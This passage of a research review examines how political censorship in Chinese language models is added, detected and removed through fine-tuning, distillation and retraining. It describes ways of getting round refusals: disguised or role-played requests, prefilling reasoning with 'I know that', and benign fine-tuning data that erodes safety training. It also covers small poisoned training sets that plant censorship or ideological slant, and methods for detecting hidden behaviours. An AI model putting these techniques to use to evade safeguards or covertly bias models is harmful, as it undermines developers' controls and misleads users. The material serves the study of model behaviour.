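It is less clear why the smaller model still did not reveal 27% of the facts. It may not have learned them, or the training may have left some of the censorship in place. Researchers could test this by asking it about equally obscure facts on uncensored subjects, such as dissidents in communist Poland. If it revealed about three quarters of those as well, censorship would probably explain few of the missing facts about China.

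### Ordinary chat data

For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. Alpaca was not designed to teach honesty, but it made the models more truthful too. One possible explanation is that any further training weakens the censorship. Another is that the Qwen models picked up some of the attitudes in Alpaca's answers, which a Western model generated.

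To separate these explanations, the researchers kept Alpaca's questions and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write new answers. Training on the new answers did not improve honesty. Honesty scores fell according to the study's main text, but an appendix describes them as close to their level before training. In either case, further training was not enough by itself, and it mattered who wrote the answers.

The evidence is thin, because the researchers compared these training sets on only the ten questions they had set aside for tuning. Western attitudes also can't be necessary for the effect, since the honesty examples that worked best came from Qwen. The style of the answers could be a third explanation. Alpaca's original answers are often short and plain, unlike a modern chat model's, so learning to imitate them might change a Qwen model more than learning to imitate DeepSeek's answers would.

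### Evidence that the sensitivity comes from post-training

If censorship suppresses knowledge that a model already has, it was probably added after pretraining. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested this by comparing Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B before post-training with the finished chat model.

Post-training changes how a model handles nearly every prompt, so comparing the earlier version directly with the chat model would show differences on nearly every subject. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the earlier version to reproduce the chat model's activations on the order of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. This teaches it the general effects of post-training. But these prompts contain little or nothing about rare subjects, so the earlier version can't learn any special treatment the chat model gives them. The researchers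 then ran both versions on new prompts and added up the remaining differences between their activations. A large total suggests that post-training did something particular to the prompt's subject.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each about a different subject or kind of request. The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest average difference, about five standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the corresponding versions of Meta's Llama 2, where the same group fell below the average. Training a model to chat therefore does not always produce the result seen in Qwen.

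The signal was modest compared with others in the study. Models with a deliberately planted hidden behavior scored from 7 to 205 standard deviations on the same measure, and an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored less than one. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that their method cannot show intent. Alibaba may have trained the chat model to censor, or the difference may be a side effect of some other part of post-training.

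The comparison also detects only what post-training changed. It would miss a slant that both versions share, such as the one Sanchez's experiments suggest Qwen3 models may have even before post-training.

### The elasticity account

If post-training is the source of the censorship, the model's pretraining may help to undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model tends to drift back toward the behavior it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a model is harder to move away from its pretrained behavior than to move back. Rebound means that the further post-training has moved a model, the faster it returns when trained in the opposite direction. The paper won a best-paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

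Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. The model has limited capacity, so it favors the larger set of data, and when a small amount of new training disturbs it, it gives up more of its fit to the smaller set. In simplified form, their result is:

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D₁| is the amount of data in the first training, |D₂| is the amount in post-training, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how far the new training moves the model from its first training and its post-training, respectively. If the first training used 1,000 times as much data as post-training, the model moves about 1,000 times as far from its post-training as from its first training. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

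The proof depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which the researchers list as its main limitation. The proof also describes a model trained on all the data together. In practice, developers train in stages and the most recent stage has an advantage, so the equation is a poor guide to how many examples they would need.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss (a smaller prediction error) in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and an earlier copy's answers may simply be easier to predict.

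To test for rebound, the researchers trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first kind of example lost that behavior faster at first, then more slowly. In further tests, the early loss was also faster in larger models and in models pretrained on more text. If this trend continued up to the size of R1, censorship in such a model would be easier to reverse, but the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

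### Later tests of elasticity

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) confirmed the rebound in newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and found that it works in both directions. When they trained a model to misbehave and then trained it on harmless answers, the misbehavior nearly vanished within a few steps. A model therefore has no special tendency to become less safe. If the same holds for political rules, censorship added to an American model should be about as fragile as the censorship Alibaba adds to its own models.

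They also found that training on Alpaca weakened a model's safety training, even though nothing in Alpaca contradicts it. The effect was strongest when the safety examples all used the same fixed wording, and weakest when they varied in style. This may matter for R1, whose censored answers are mostly stock paragraphs with no reasoning before them. If DeepSeek trained R1 to give these answers using equally uniform examples, they should be unusually easy to train away.

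Huang and colleagues also trained models to adopt a behavior, reversed the training until the behavior was back near its starting level, and then repeated the original training. The models learned faster the second time, and a longer first round led to faster relearning. Reversing a behavior evidently leaves traces that can't be detected by testing the model's answers. A decensored model might therefore be easier to censor again than one that was never censored, though the experiments covered safety, misbehavior and the tone of film reviews, not politics.

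In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined which harmless examples cause the drift. They sorted 15,000 ordinary instructions by how strongly each would change the model's parameters, then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different groups of 3,000. The original model complied with 2% of harmful requests in their test. Compliance rose to 18% after training on the examples that cause the largest changes, but only to 6% after training on examples from the middle of the range. Training on those high-change examples also left the model closer to its state before post-training.

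The examples with the largest effect were mostly tasks with very short answers, where a chat model would normally write much more. This somewhat supports the idea that Alpaca's original answers weakened Qwen's censorship because of their style. But when Bach and colleagues checked whether these examples push the parameters back toward their earlier values, they found only modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, and they did not test political answers.

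### Whether censorship is easier to remove than to add

Elasticity predicts this if a model's pretraining included ordinary accounts of Tiananmen and post-training taught it to avoid them. Removing the censorship then moves the model back toward what it learned in pretraining, while adding censorship moves it away. The condition may fail for subjects on which the pretraining text already favored the official account. A model that drifted back on those subjects would stop refusing to answer, but its answers would still favor that account.

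Some results fit the prediction. Training on everyday instructions made the Qwen models more truthful, and a few thousand unrelated examples led them to state facts that Alibaba's training had suppressed. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model but dropped it because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. They suggest this may be because its Llama base had not been censored. That would fit elasticity, but another possible explanation is that DeepSeek's distillation examples contained very little about politics.

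Other results are harder to reconcile with elasticity. If any disturbance sent a model back toward its first training, training on Alpaca's questions with DeepSeek's answers should have weakened the censorship too. The 8-bit version of R1 1776 fits even less well. Quantization returned it to DeepSeek's censorship, which came from an intermediate stage of its training, when it should have moved toward the uncensored Llama model underneath. Elasticity is a theory about fine-tuning, so it need not apply to quantization, but the traces that Huang and colleagues found seem a better explanation than a general pull toward the first training. Researchers have also trained censorship into models that lacked it with few examples, so adding and removing censorship are unlikely to differ much in difficulty.

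None of these studies fairly compared adding censorship with removing it. A fair comparison would use one model, the same questions and the same number of examples, with half of the runs adding censorship and half removing it. So far, the evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, that political censorship is easy to loosen with further training, partly because the facts are still in the model, but may be just as easy to add.

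### Neither a mask nor an essence

In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, concludes that censorship is a substantial but partly editable part of what R1 learned, with DeepSeek's filters on top. Lin argues that it is not a mask over an honest model, despite evidence that the facts survive, because fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills. There is also no neutral model underneath, since the text used in the first training has its own omissions and biases. But Lin doesn't consider censorship an unchangeable part of R1, because other developers have retrained the model to answer.

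Lin's article argues from published cases, with no new experiments, and accepts reports that developers removed the particular parameters responsible for the censorship, though the evidence for that is weak. The rest of the argument is stronger for some kinds of answer than for others. For factual answers, the mask is a fairly good comparison, since Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking already contained much of the information it had been denying and could produce it after training on unrelated subjects. But Frank's edit of Qwen3-8B removed the refusals and the facts together, which should not happen if the censorship were a separate layer.

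The comparison does not apply at all to disputed political questions, such as whether Taiwan should be independent, because these questions have no hidden true answer for honesty training to uncover.

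## DeepSeek-R1-Safe and stricter political rules in China

Retraining can also make R1 stricter. On September 18, 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that it had developed with Zhejiang University to comply with China's content rules. This is an example of recensoring, which means training a released model to follow a state's content rules when it previously followed them weakly or not at all. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, graduated from Zhejiang University, but according to Reuters, neither he nor DeepSeek appeared to be involved. Huawei didn't need their help because it could download R1, as Perplexity and Microsoft had.

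By then, DeepSeek had released its own stricter version of R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528. Outside groups have tested that model's political answers, but nearly everything known about DeepSeek-R1-Safe comes from its developers.

### How Huawei and Zhejiang University trained the model

Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("DeepSeek-R1-Safe Framework"), the model's code page, briefly describes the training. The developers first built a set of safety examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". They then fine-tuned the full R1 on safety examples, adjusted its behavior further with reinforcement learning, and tested its safety and general abilities.

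The training examples include reasoning about safety as well as safe answers. Perplexity had used examples with full reasoning to get R1 to answer political questions, while Huawei and the university used reasoning for the opposite purpose. Training R1 to reason about political questions doesn't necessarily make it more open, because a model can also learn reasoning that leads to a refusal.

The page doesn't give the number of training examples, the laws they are based on or the share that concern politics. Its files include a script for running the model, but none of the examples. Outsiders could test the finished model because its weights are on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, but the supplied script requires at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers.

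Huawei used 1,000 of its own Ascend chips for the training, which gave it a commercial reason to publicize the project. Chinese companies have relied heavily on the American company Nvidia's chips, and the government wants them to stop. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) suggests that Huawei succeeded where DeepSeek had failed, since DeepSeek had reportedly tried to build its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips before going back to Nvidia's. But retraining a finished model normally takes far less computation than making a new one, so DeepSeek-R1-Safe is weak evidence that Ascend chips could have handled R2.

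### What Huawei's scores measure

Reuters and Jackson reported these results, all from Huawei's own tests:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain requests for 14 kinds of harmful content | nearly 100% blocked |
| Disguised requests | about 40% blocked |
| Overall defense score | 83% |
| Lead over models including Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and R1 | 8% to 15% |
| Loss of general ability compared with R1 | less than 1% |

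The 14 kinds of content include politically sensitive material, toxic speech and incitement to illegal activities. In the statement Reuters quotes, Huawei says the model is nearly 100% successful at blocking all the kinds together, although Reuters opens its story by applying that figure to political topics. Huawei's figure therefore combines political censorship with safety refusals that most developers would want.

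For plain requests, the combined score is still some guide to how the model handled political ones. If the test had equal numbers of requests for each kind of content and the model blocked 99% overall, it would have blocked 86% of the political requests even if every failure was political. The 40% figure for disguised requests is much less informative, because the model could have blocked all of the political ones or none.

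The overall score depends on how many disguised requests Huawei included. If 83% is the average over plain and disguised requests, about 28% of the requests were disguised. An equal split would have given about 70%.

Huawei's lead over R1 is also hard to interpret. If the lead is in percentage points, the rival models scored between 68% and 75%. R1 could have reached about 70% by blocking 95% of plain requests and 10% of disguised ones, or by blocking 80% of plain requests and 40% of disguised ones. In the first case, the new training would have helped mainly with disguised requests, and in the second, only with plain ones. It is also unclear whether Huawei tested the original R1 or R1-0528, DeepSeek's stricter update, because it identifies the model only by its 671 billion parameters, and both versions have that many.

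None of these scores measures unnecessary refusals, which China's national standard limits. That standard took effect six weeks after Huawei's announcement. It covers 31 risks, so a high score on Huawei's 14 kinds of content doesn't show that the model would pass.

The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei tested general ability with MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and C-Eval (Chinese exam questions). The loss of less than 1% on these tests is similar to what Perplexity and Microsoft reported after loosening R1's political rules, so tightening the rules seems to have had similarly little effect on general ability.

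### Why disguised requests get through

Huawei disguised requests with invented scenarios, role-playing and coded text. For example, a user who wants a forbidden account of the Tiananmen massacre might write the question in a simple cipher or ask the model to play a historian giving a lecture. The user is still requesting the same information, but the wording differs from the plain requests in a typical set of safety examples.

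The fall from nearly 100% to about 40% suggests that the model learned to refuse requests it recognizes as forbidden, without losing the ability to fulfill them. If the training had erased the information, disguising a request would not recover it. The original R1's political censorship is similarly shallow, since changing the prompt gets around most of it.

Disguising requests weakens any model's safety refusals, but the size of the drop varies a great deal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried a common disguising technique on several models. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). DeepSeek-R1-Safe let through about 60% in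 Huawei's test. The two tests used different requests, so they can't establish how much better Huawei's model is than R1-0528, but the American result shows that developers can do much better than 60%.

A model that refuses disguised requests may still lose its censorship through further training. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1-Safe could fine-tune it on political answers, as Perplexity did with R1. A researcher could test whether Huawei's training made the censorship harder to remove by fine-tuning R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Safe on the same examples and comparing how many each needs before it answers political questions.

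### DeepSeek's own stricter update

DeepSeek released R1-0528 on May 28, 2025, about four months after the original R1. The SpeechMap project asked several Chinese models 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects in English, Chinese and Finnish. Another AI model sorted the responses into complete answers, evasions and refusals.

China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) compares DeepSeek models' answers to 50 questions in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024 gave complete answers to 26 (52%) and the original R1 to 15 (30%). R1-0528 gave only one complete answer and evaded nearly all the other questions. The choice of judge can affect which answers count as evasive, but a fall from 15 complete answers to one is too large to explain that way.

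In its own tests, China Media Project also found a change in style. The original R1 often gave a long answer that left out some facts or dismissed criticism as bias. R1-0528 more often replied with a short official statement, for example that Tibet is an inalienable part of China. In Chinese, it did this even on some subjects that have little to do with China. When asked in Chinese about Donald Trump's complaints against Harvard University, it replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States, but it answered the same question in detail in English.

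On SpeechMap's questions in English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the original R1, with some exceptions. For example, both versions answered in English that Arunachal Pradesh, a state governed by India, has been part of China since ancient times. An English-speaking user who asked a few questions could easily conclude that DeepSeek had relaxed its rules, even though it had made them much stricter for users in China.

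Both versions of R1 come from the same base model, so the difference between them most likely comes from post-training. China Media Project thinks DeepSeek tightened its rules because the government had started to depend on its models. By the end of February 2025, 72 local governments were adapting the models for public services, and Liang had attended a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on timing. The internet regulator's campaign on AI services, which began in April, and the national standard China issued that month also fit the timing. They cannot have started the tightening, though, because a March update of V3 was already more evasive than the original V3.

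### CAISI's tests of political answers

CAISI also tested the models' answers to political questions. It ran the models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have affected the results. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that there were 190 questions, covering Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

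CAISI's experts looked for specific inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models. For V3.1, a general-purpose model released after R1-0528, TechRepublic reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The September announcement doesn't include a separate political score for R1-0528.

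In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. In Chinese, both models scored about 26%. Kimi scored 7% in English and less in Spanish and Arabic.

For each question, CAISI has a list of party talking points, and the 26% is the average share of them that the models' answers supported, not the share of questions that the models censored. An answer that supported one of four talking points would score 25%. A refusal would probably score zero because it supports no claim, so a model could censor heavily and still do well on this test. CAISI had also added questions and talking points since September, so the 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12%.

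CAISI's findings support SpeechMap's because the two tests measure different things. SpeechMap measures whether a model answers the question, while CAISI measures whether the answer repeats official claims. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to beat Chinese ones, and the September announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Its comparisons between countries therefore deserve some caution, but it has no obvious reason to favor one Chinese model over another.

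Despite these stricter rules, R1-0528 still has much of the information it withholds. DeepSeek had changed what the model writes by default, but Casademunt and colleagues could get most of the facts from it through prompting alone.

### Official accounts in image-and-text models

R1-0528's evasions show that a model can become stricter without refusing more often. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in nine small open-weight models that accept images as well as text. Seven were Chinese, one was from Meta and one was from the French company Mistral.

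The main test used 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests. The researchers asked each model to describe each image three times in Chinese and three times in English. For 52 of the subjects, they also compared the description of an image with the answer to a question that simply named the subject. Together with a further test on altered images, these tests produced 21,708 answers.

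Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, read every answer. They recorded refusals separately from narrative steering, where an answer promotes the government's account. The researchers call this state-aligned framing. For example, one model described a column of tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". A search for typical refusal phrases caught only 4.6% of the answers that contained narrative steering.

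The language of the question had the clearest effect. The models promoted the official account in 16.0% of their Chinese answers and 5.9% of their English ones, and the rate was higher in Chinese for every model. Even for the two non-Chinese models, it rose from 1.6% in English to 6.4% in Chinese. As with the American models in Osmonbekov's report, the language of a question can make a model favor the official account even though nobody deliberately trained it to.

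The difference between Chinese and other models was less certain. Claude found narrative steering in 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers and 4.0% of the others', a ratio of about 3, while GPT-5.5 found a ratio of only 1.6. With seven models in one group and two in the other, the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Naming a subject produced more narrative steering than showing a picture of it (36.5% compared with 9.8%) and more refusals (25.0% compared with 1.4%). The models may have been more neutral about the pictures partly because they often failed to recognize what was in them.

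The researchers then compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 2,412 answers from each:

| Model | Refusals | Narrative steering | Typical length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Frank found a similar change in Qwen's text answers, but used only 16 questions per model. The new figures come from far more data, but they are probably too low. Three human experts labeled 200 of the answers, and Claude had found only 44% of the cases that most of them considered narrative steering. But the experts often disagreed about which answers were narrative steering, so their majority view is an uncertain standard.

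Between the first and last generations, narrative steering rose by 28.2 percentage points while refusals fell by 4.4. The drop in refusals is too small to explain most of that increase, although Yang and colleagues describe the change as a move from refusal to reframing. Most of the increase would have to come from questions that the oldest model answered without promoting the government's view.

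Narrative steering may have increased between model generations because of stricter political training, which China's national standard gives developers an incentive to do. But the newer models also write answers about four times as long, which leaves more room for official phrases, and they may recognize more of the people and events in the images. A model that recognizes only a crowd in a square can't give the official account of what happened there. Counting narrative steering only in answers that correctly identify the subject would help test the effect of recognition. If steering still increased between generations, better recognition could not be the whole explanation.

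## Passing censorship to Llama and Qwen models through training examples

Huawei and Zhejiang University made R1 stricter on purpose. A developer can also spread political censorship by accident when training a new model on a censored model's answers. DeepSeek trained six smaller models this way, starting from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models.

The method is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many prompts and fine-tunes a smaller model on them. The smaller model, called the student, has access only to these examples, not to the parameters of the stronger model, called the teacher. Whether the student learns to censor should therefore depend mostly on whether the examples include censored answers.

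### DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

DeepSeek trained the Llama and Qwen models on 804,745 examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. About three quarters are mathematics and code, and another 3% are science and logic. Any political answers are most likely among the remaining 177,812, which cover writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model's identity. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, a model that also censors some political questions.

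DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 and the six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples. An earlier version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples, and the finished R1 wrote none of the 800,000. Only R1 then went through a final round of reinforcement learning, in which DeepSeek used its safety grader. If R1 learned its political rules mainly from that grader, the smaller models would have missed most of them.

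The training examples may also explain thought suppression, in which R1 skips its reasoning on sensitive questions. DeepSeek left the reasoning out of examples for simple prompts such as "hello". If the data from DeepSeek-V3 included stock answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen, DeepSeek may have left the reasoning out of those too, which would teach a model to skip reasoning on those subjects. This is a guess, because DeepSeek has not published the examples.

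### Censorship in the distilled models

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to all six distilled models. Their percentages convert to these numbers:

| Base model | Developer | Censored answers out of 10,030 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 15 |

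Most of the censored answers were about Tiananmen. In one, the model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning, then gave DeepSeek's stock apology. A model is unlikely to have learned that combination from Alibaba or Meta, so the 800,000 examples probably included at least a few censored answers, as Naseh and colleagues suggest.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan's sovereignty, states without qualification that R1's censorship transfers to the models distilled from it. A rate of 0.15% to 0.30% is weak support for that, but other tests found much more censorship. Rager and colleagues sorted Chinese political topics into 12 groups and found that the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama refused requests in all 12, while Meta's original Llama 3.3 refused none. In its own test, Perplexity measured the distilled model's censorship at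 about 80%.

Casademunt and colleagues, by contrast, dropped the same model from their study because it produced far fewer false statements than R1, though they give no figures.

The two Llama-based models are the best evidence of what DeepSeek's examples passed on, because the Qwen-based models could have learned an official slant from Alibaba. In Frank's study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda more often than the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

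Llama models are also somewhat cautious about politics. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 refuses some political prompts with almost no harmful intent. Rager and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 refuses general topics such as "politics" and "politically sensitive topics". But the published list for Llama has no entries specific to China, while the distilled model's list includes Xi Jinping, Chinese government policy and anything that could damage China's national image, so those refusals must have come from DeepSeek's examples.

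### Why the measurements differ

The results differ partly because the tests counted different things. Rager and colleagues marked a whole group as refused if their audit found refused topics within it, so refusals in 12 out of 12 groups could still be rare in ordinary use. Casademunt and colleagues looked for falsehoods, and a refusal usually contains none, so a model that refused often could still seem fairly honest in their test. Naseh and colleagues counted stock official answers as well as refusals, so their definition of censorship does not explain the low rates they found.

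The choice of questions also explains those low rates poorly. Naseh and colleagues used only questions that R1 censors, which should make inherited censorship easier to find. However, most of their questions came from social media and covered a wide range of subjects, whereas the audit repeatedly tested subjects the model had already refused to discuss. Such an audit will find more refusals than a broad sample, even in the same model.

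The form of the prompts probably mattered more. Naseh and colleagues asked questions, while the audit used requests for help. For the topic "negative evaluations of Chinese leaders", a natural request is for help writing one. A model might explain what critics say about Xi Jinping but decline to write criticism of him.

The two tests also used different languages. Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models only in English. The audit used Chinese requests for topics written in Chinese, which were all but three of the roughly 50 topics published for the distilled Llama. If the censored training examples were mostly in Chinese, an English test could easily miss their effect.

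Another difference may be whether the model had to reason. Naseh and colleagues may have used DeepSeek's recommended setting, which makes its models reason, whereas in the audit the model could evidently skip its reasoning. Rager and colleagues examined 300 responses, half of them refusals, and found that the reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals. Judging by their other figures, it was also empty in nearly two thirds of the non-refusals. Some of these were short, ordinary answers, and others were longer answers that followed the Chinese government's position.

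Getting the model to start reasoning can stop a refusal. When Rager and colleagues began its reasoning with "I know that", for example, the model went on to describe the Tiananmen protests. Forcing it to skip its reasoning had much less effect on harmless requests, as it refused only three out of 100, including a question about types of tea. Empty reasoning therefore seems to be mainly a sign that the model has recognized a sensitive subject, and isn't enough on its own to cause a refusal.

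Language and reasoning seem the most likely explanations for the gap, but nobody has tested them separately. Researchers could do so easily by putting Naseh and colleagues' questions to the distilled Llama in English and Chinese, with and without the recommended setting. For comparison, they should run R1 from its weights, because DeepSeek's service can make R1 look stricter than the models distilled from it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when R1 was sent 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API, it sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which a downloaded model would not produce.

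### Training a Qwen model to censor questions about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues controlled the number of censored training examples to find how many it takes to make a student model censor. DeepSeek's distilled models cannot be used to measure this because only DeepSeek knows how many censored examples were in their training data. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model already trained to chat, and 1,000 reasoning examples from earlier research. They added up to 30 questions about Taiwan, each paired with R1's stock answer, and fine-tuned the model with five passes over the whole set.

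They then tested the model on 200 other questions about Taiwan that R1 censors. With 30 censored examples in its training set, the model censored 191 of the questions (95.5%). With ten, or 1% of the training set, it censored 82%.

Naseh and colleagues also tried choosing the ten examples in other ways:

| Ten examples added | New Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random, with R1's stock answers | 164 of 200 (82%) |
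| One from each of ten subtopics, with R1's stock answers | 169 of 200 (84.5%) |
| All with the same refusal sentence | 197 of 200 (98.5%) |

Covering more subtopics made little difference, and a difference of five questions could easily be due to chance. Using one fixed refusal made a large difference, probably because a single sentence is easier to learn than ten different paragraphs.

A fixed refusal also has drawbacks for a censor. A Chinese provider that gave the same refusal to every question about Taiwan might exceed the national standard's limit on refusals. If Huang and colleagues' results on uniformly worded safety examples apply to politics, the refusal would also be easier to remove through further training.

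The censored examples did little damage to the model's other abilities:

| Censored examples added | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new training | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| 0 | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
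| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME has only 30 problems, and scores on it range from three correct answers to seven with no clear pattern. On MATH-500, every model trained on censored examples solved 9 to 23 fewer of the 500 problems than the model trained on none. The censored examples could have caused this drop, but the scores don't fall as the number of examples rises, and a single example about Taiwan is unlikely to make a model worse at mathematics. The model trained on no censored examples may have scored higher by chance.

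### Effects outside Taiwan

The model also began to censor subjects that were not in its training examples. Naseh and colleagues tested it on 20 questions from each of ten other categories that R1 censors. The more Taiwan examples they had added, the more of these questions the model censored, though the effect was weaker than on questions about Taiwan.

This is useful to a censor, who would not need examples for every forbidden subject, but it also makes the result harder to control. The experiment tested only questions that R1 censors, so it doesn't show whether the model would also give official answers to harmless questions about Taiwan, such as where to eat in Taipei, or to political questions about other countries.

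The censored examples also made the model more likely to answer questions in biology, chemistry and physics without writing out any reasoning. R1's censored answers contain no reasoning, so the model seems to have learned to skip reasoning in general as well as to give an official answer on Taiwan. The science answers were not necessarily wrong, and scores on GPQA, which covers the same three sciences, did not fall. But the main purpose of this kind of training is to teach reasoning, so a developer would probably want to prevent this side effect. Writing reasoning for the censored examples, as Huawei and Zhejiang University did for their safety examples, might help.

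### Why the starting model matters

The Taiwan experiment is strong evidence that a few examples can make a model censor, but it used one small model and one subject. Alibaba, the Chinese company that developed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had probably already trained it to handle political questions cautiously, so the ten examples may have mainly strengthened existing behavior. A Western model might therefore need more than ten examples.

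Nobody seems to have published a test that adds the same Taiwan examples to the training of a Llama model of similar size, though it would be simple to do. The closest evidence comes from DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, which show that a Western model can pick up Chinese political refusals from training examples, but not how many examples it needs.

The two cases may also differ in the share of training examples that were censored. Thirty examples out of 1,030 is about 3%, and the same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 would be roughly 23,000. DeepSeek may have included far fewer, which could explain why its distilled models censored so little in English. It isn't clear whether the share of censored examples or their total number matters more. Researchers could test this by adding the same 30 examples to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 others.

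### Political slant in Western models after a little training

Other experiments have used similarly small training sets to change the political opinions of Western models. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, with one version of the answers leaning right and another leaning left. Both versions were written in dry academic prose and passed moderation checks.

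The training also changed the models' answers on subjects that were not in the examples, including criminal justice and the environment. The model trained on right-leaning answers generally moved right, and the one trained on left-leaning answers moved left. When the researchers asked open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. Mathematics scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

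A language model that could have political leanings judged most of the answers, but the researchers found the same pattern with multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. On an independent set of opinion questions, the changes were small but in the expected directions. A partisan score that started at 0.05 fell to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

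The training data did not have to be openly political to move the model left. Graham and colleagues also used 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflicts that emphasized systemic causes and the affected employee's perspective. These moved the model about 90% as far left as the economics answers did. A company could plausibly use such data to build an assistant for its personnel department without intending to change the model's answers on other topics.

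Fine-tuning had broader effects than prompting. When the researchers put five of the economics examples in the original model's prompt instead of training on them, it shifted nearly as far as the fine-tuned model on economics, but much less on other subjects. Telling it to act as a certain kind of economist changed its tone more than its politics. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning made models much better at representing five political positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right, while explicit instructions added little.

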